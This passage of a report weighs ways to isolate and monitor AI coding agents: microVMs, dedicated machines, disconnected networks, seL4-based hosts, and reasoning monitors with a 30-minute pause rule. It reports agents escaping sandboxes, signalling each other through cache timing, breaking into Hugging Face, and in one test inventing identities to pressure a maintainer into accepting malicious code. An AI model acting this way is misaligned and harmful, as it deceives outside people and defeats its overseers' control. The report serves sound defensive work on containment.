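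The network and the management system still connect a dedicated physical machine to others. It is also harder to clean than a virtual machine, which an operator can delete in a moment. An agent that gains full control of a physical machine may be able to change its firmware, the built-in software that starts it, and that change can survive a reinstallation. Running the agent in a microVM on a dedicated machine is safer than running it directly on the hardware.

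### Removing the network

According to Turner, the NCSC considers the most robust approach for particularly risky work to be a disconnected environment with tools and information downloaded in advance. For other work, it recommends blocking all connections except those explicitly allowed.

An experiment on lists of forbidden commands supports that preference for short lists of what is allowed. Rashidi describes an automated tool that tested 1,709 such lists from GitHub and found ways around 69 to 98.6 percent of them, depending on the type of bypass. These lists covered commands, not network addresses, but anyone writing either kind has the same difficulty of thinking of everything an agent might try.

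The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* provides a more direct test, because the institute's agents did harm without escaping their sandboxes. The report covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge in July 2026. The agents worked in virtual machines and none tried to break out, but the institute had given them open internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

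A stronger hypervisor would have changed nothing in those runs. They were unusual because the institute had turned off the developers' safety filters, and because errors in some of the instructions made the task look impossible by legitimate means. But nearly every coding agent also has a reason to download tools.

Operators usually can't just disconnect an agent from the network, because the language model that directs it runs elsewhere and has to send it commands and receive its output. The top level of the NCSC's network scale solves this by hosting the model locally, but this puts the weights in the same isolated network as the sandbox, where a successful escape might reach them. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC also advises separating the agent's execution from the service that runs the model. An operator who wants both local hosting and this separation needs at least two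 machines in the isolated network, with a very narrow connection between them.

### Kernels with machine-checked proofs

The remaining way to stop depending on Linux as the host is to replace it with a kernel small enough to prove correct. The best-known such kernel is seL4. In 2009, Klein and colleagues published a computer-checked proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code do only what a mathematical specification allows. The proof rules out classes of error such as writing outside a block of memory. Researchers later proved that a correctly configured seL4 keeps programs from reading or changing each other's data without permission. For some processors, they also extended the proof from the C code to the compiled program.

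A coding agent can't do much on seL4 directly, because its tools are built for Linux. It would instead use a Linux virtual machine running on top of seL4. The network code and the virtual machine monitor would run as ordinary programs outside the kernel. They wouldn't need correctness proofs, because seL4 would confine them. A flaw like PwnEscape, in the code that receives a guest's packets, would give the model control of the network program but not of the host's memory.

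This depends on several assumptions. The original proof assumed that the hardware, the start-up code and a small amount of assembly code were correct, and it covered a kernel running on one processor core, while a server has dozens. A network card that can write directly to memory could bypass the kernel unless other hardware restricts it. The proofs also exclude leaks through timing, so they don't cover the cache channels that agents have used to exchange messages. And if the operator's configuration gives the guest access to a file it shouldn't have, seL4 will allow that access.

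The work required has also limited the approach. The 2009 proof took about 20 person-years, and an operator would still have to find drivers and management tools for its servers. For most operators, renting a cloud machine whose provider has proved part of its hypervisor, as Amazon has with Nitro, is more realistic than building on seL4.

### Counting on detection and response

A sandbox that fails may still be good enough if somebody notices the attack in time. Marchand and colleagues found that when models crashed their sandboxes, they did so at a median of 11 percent of the way through the attempt. An operator who investigates the first crash would therefore often stop the agent long before its budget ran out.

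Operators can also stop an AI agent more completely than a human intruder. The model has to receive the result of each command before it chooses the next, so cutting the model's connection ends its control of the attack. The NCSC wants operators to be able to do this immediately and to cut off network access at the same time, because even after the agent's own process is stopped, a program it left running or another model it found could continue the work.

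The main difficulty for a monitor is the speed of the attack. Most of the escapes in SandboxEscapeBench were short, so a monitor that needs several minutes would often be too late. Stronger isolation helps by making the attack take longer. Suppose a monitor has a 20 percent chance of stopping the attack in each hour, independently of the other hours. A one-hour attack would go unstopped 80 percent of the time, but a 12-hour attack, like the Trail of Bits agent's last escape, would go unstopped only 7 percent of the time. Assuming independence is optimistic, because a monitor that misses a method in the first hour may also miss it in the twelfth.

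OpenAI reports that its current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had used its investigation of the incident to make the monitors better at recognizing such behavior, so the result is weaker evidence of how they would perform in the next incident. At the UK AI Security Institute, unsanctioned activity began on July 25, and monitoring that staff had not built for the purpose raised an alert about unusual traffic on July 28. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

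### What companies changed after the incidents

OpenAI, which has described its changes in the most detail, now runs model-written code in more isolated sandboxes and designs its network so that one compromised workload or service can't by itself open a path to the internet or to other internal networks. Artifactory had been such a path. OpenAI is also building automated tests in which its own models continually attack these boundaries.

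OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning in all reinforcement learning and evaluations where a model at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above uses tools. For the stronger Astra models, the requirement covers all tool use. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* describes a further layer that examines the model's internal activity at every token and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators. Staff must pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

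OpenAI paused some training for two weeks to make these changes. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, it restarted a large training run on August 28, after the new requirements were in place. The September escape through a gap in DNS filtering came less than a month later. That is a reason to judge announced safeguards by how they perform under attack.

Anthropic and Meta also reported incidents, and according to SecurityWeek all of them arose in tests by an outside firm, Irregular. The firm has begun publishing detailed explanations. A developer's own sandbox gives no protection when another organization runs the model. OpenAI has said it will review how it assesses requests for internet access, lowered safeguards and isolation in outside tests. It also plans to give its testing partners recommended security controls for riskier tests. The UK AI Security Institute now requires staff to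 justify internet access for each evaluation and is adding monitors that can block an agent's actions as they happen.

Cloud companies have mostly responded to particular flaws, as Vercel did with PwnEscape.

### What each option costs

| Option | Speed | Money | Effect on a coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVM with a container inside | About an eighth of a second to start | Physical servers, or nested virtualization with its risks | Almost none, unless the agent needs root |
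| Dedicated machine | Full speed, but slow to start and clean | One machine per agent, often idle | None |
| No network | No loss | Staff time to maintain a package collection | Can't fetch a missing package or look anything up |
| Verified kernel with a Linux guest | Depends on the virtual devices | Scarce expertise and custom integration | Little, if the guest supports its tools |
| Monitoring with a 30-minute rule | Pauses after serious alerts | About 20 percent of the computing used to run the model | False alarms interrupt long tasks |

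SecurityWeek reports the 20 percent as OpenAI's estimate for its own system. On a monthly bill of $1 million for running a model, that would be about $200,000. Dedicated machines may cost more or less, depending on how busy the agents keep them. If an agent uses its processor only a tenth of the time because it spends the rest waiting for the model, up to ten such agents could have shared the machine.

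Starting each task in a clean environment is becoming faster. Rashidi describes DeltaBox, a research system that saves only what has changed since the last copy and can save or restore an agent's environment in less than ten milliseconds. An operator could use a system like this to discard the sandbox after every task with little delay.

Neglecting isolation also costs money. Experts told Fortune that OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing just to investigate the Hugging Face break-in (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). The estimate excludes the engineering work and the delay to OpenAI's research.

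Operators can estimate these costs much better than the benefits. Rashidi found that researchers almost never test sandbox designs and systems for limiting an agent's permissions against each other on the same benchmark. An operator choosing between dedicated machines and a fifth more computing for monitoring therefore knows roughly what each will cost, but has no common measure of how much risk each would remove.
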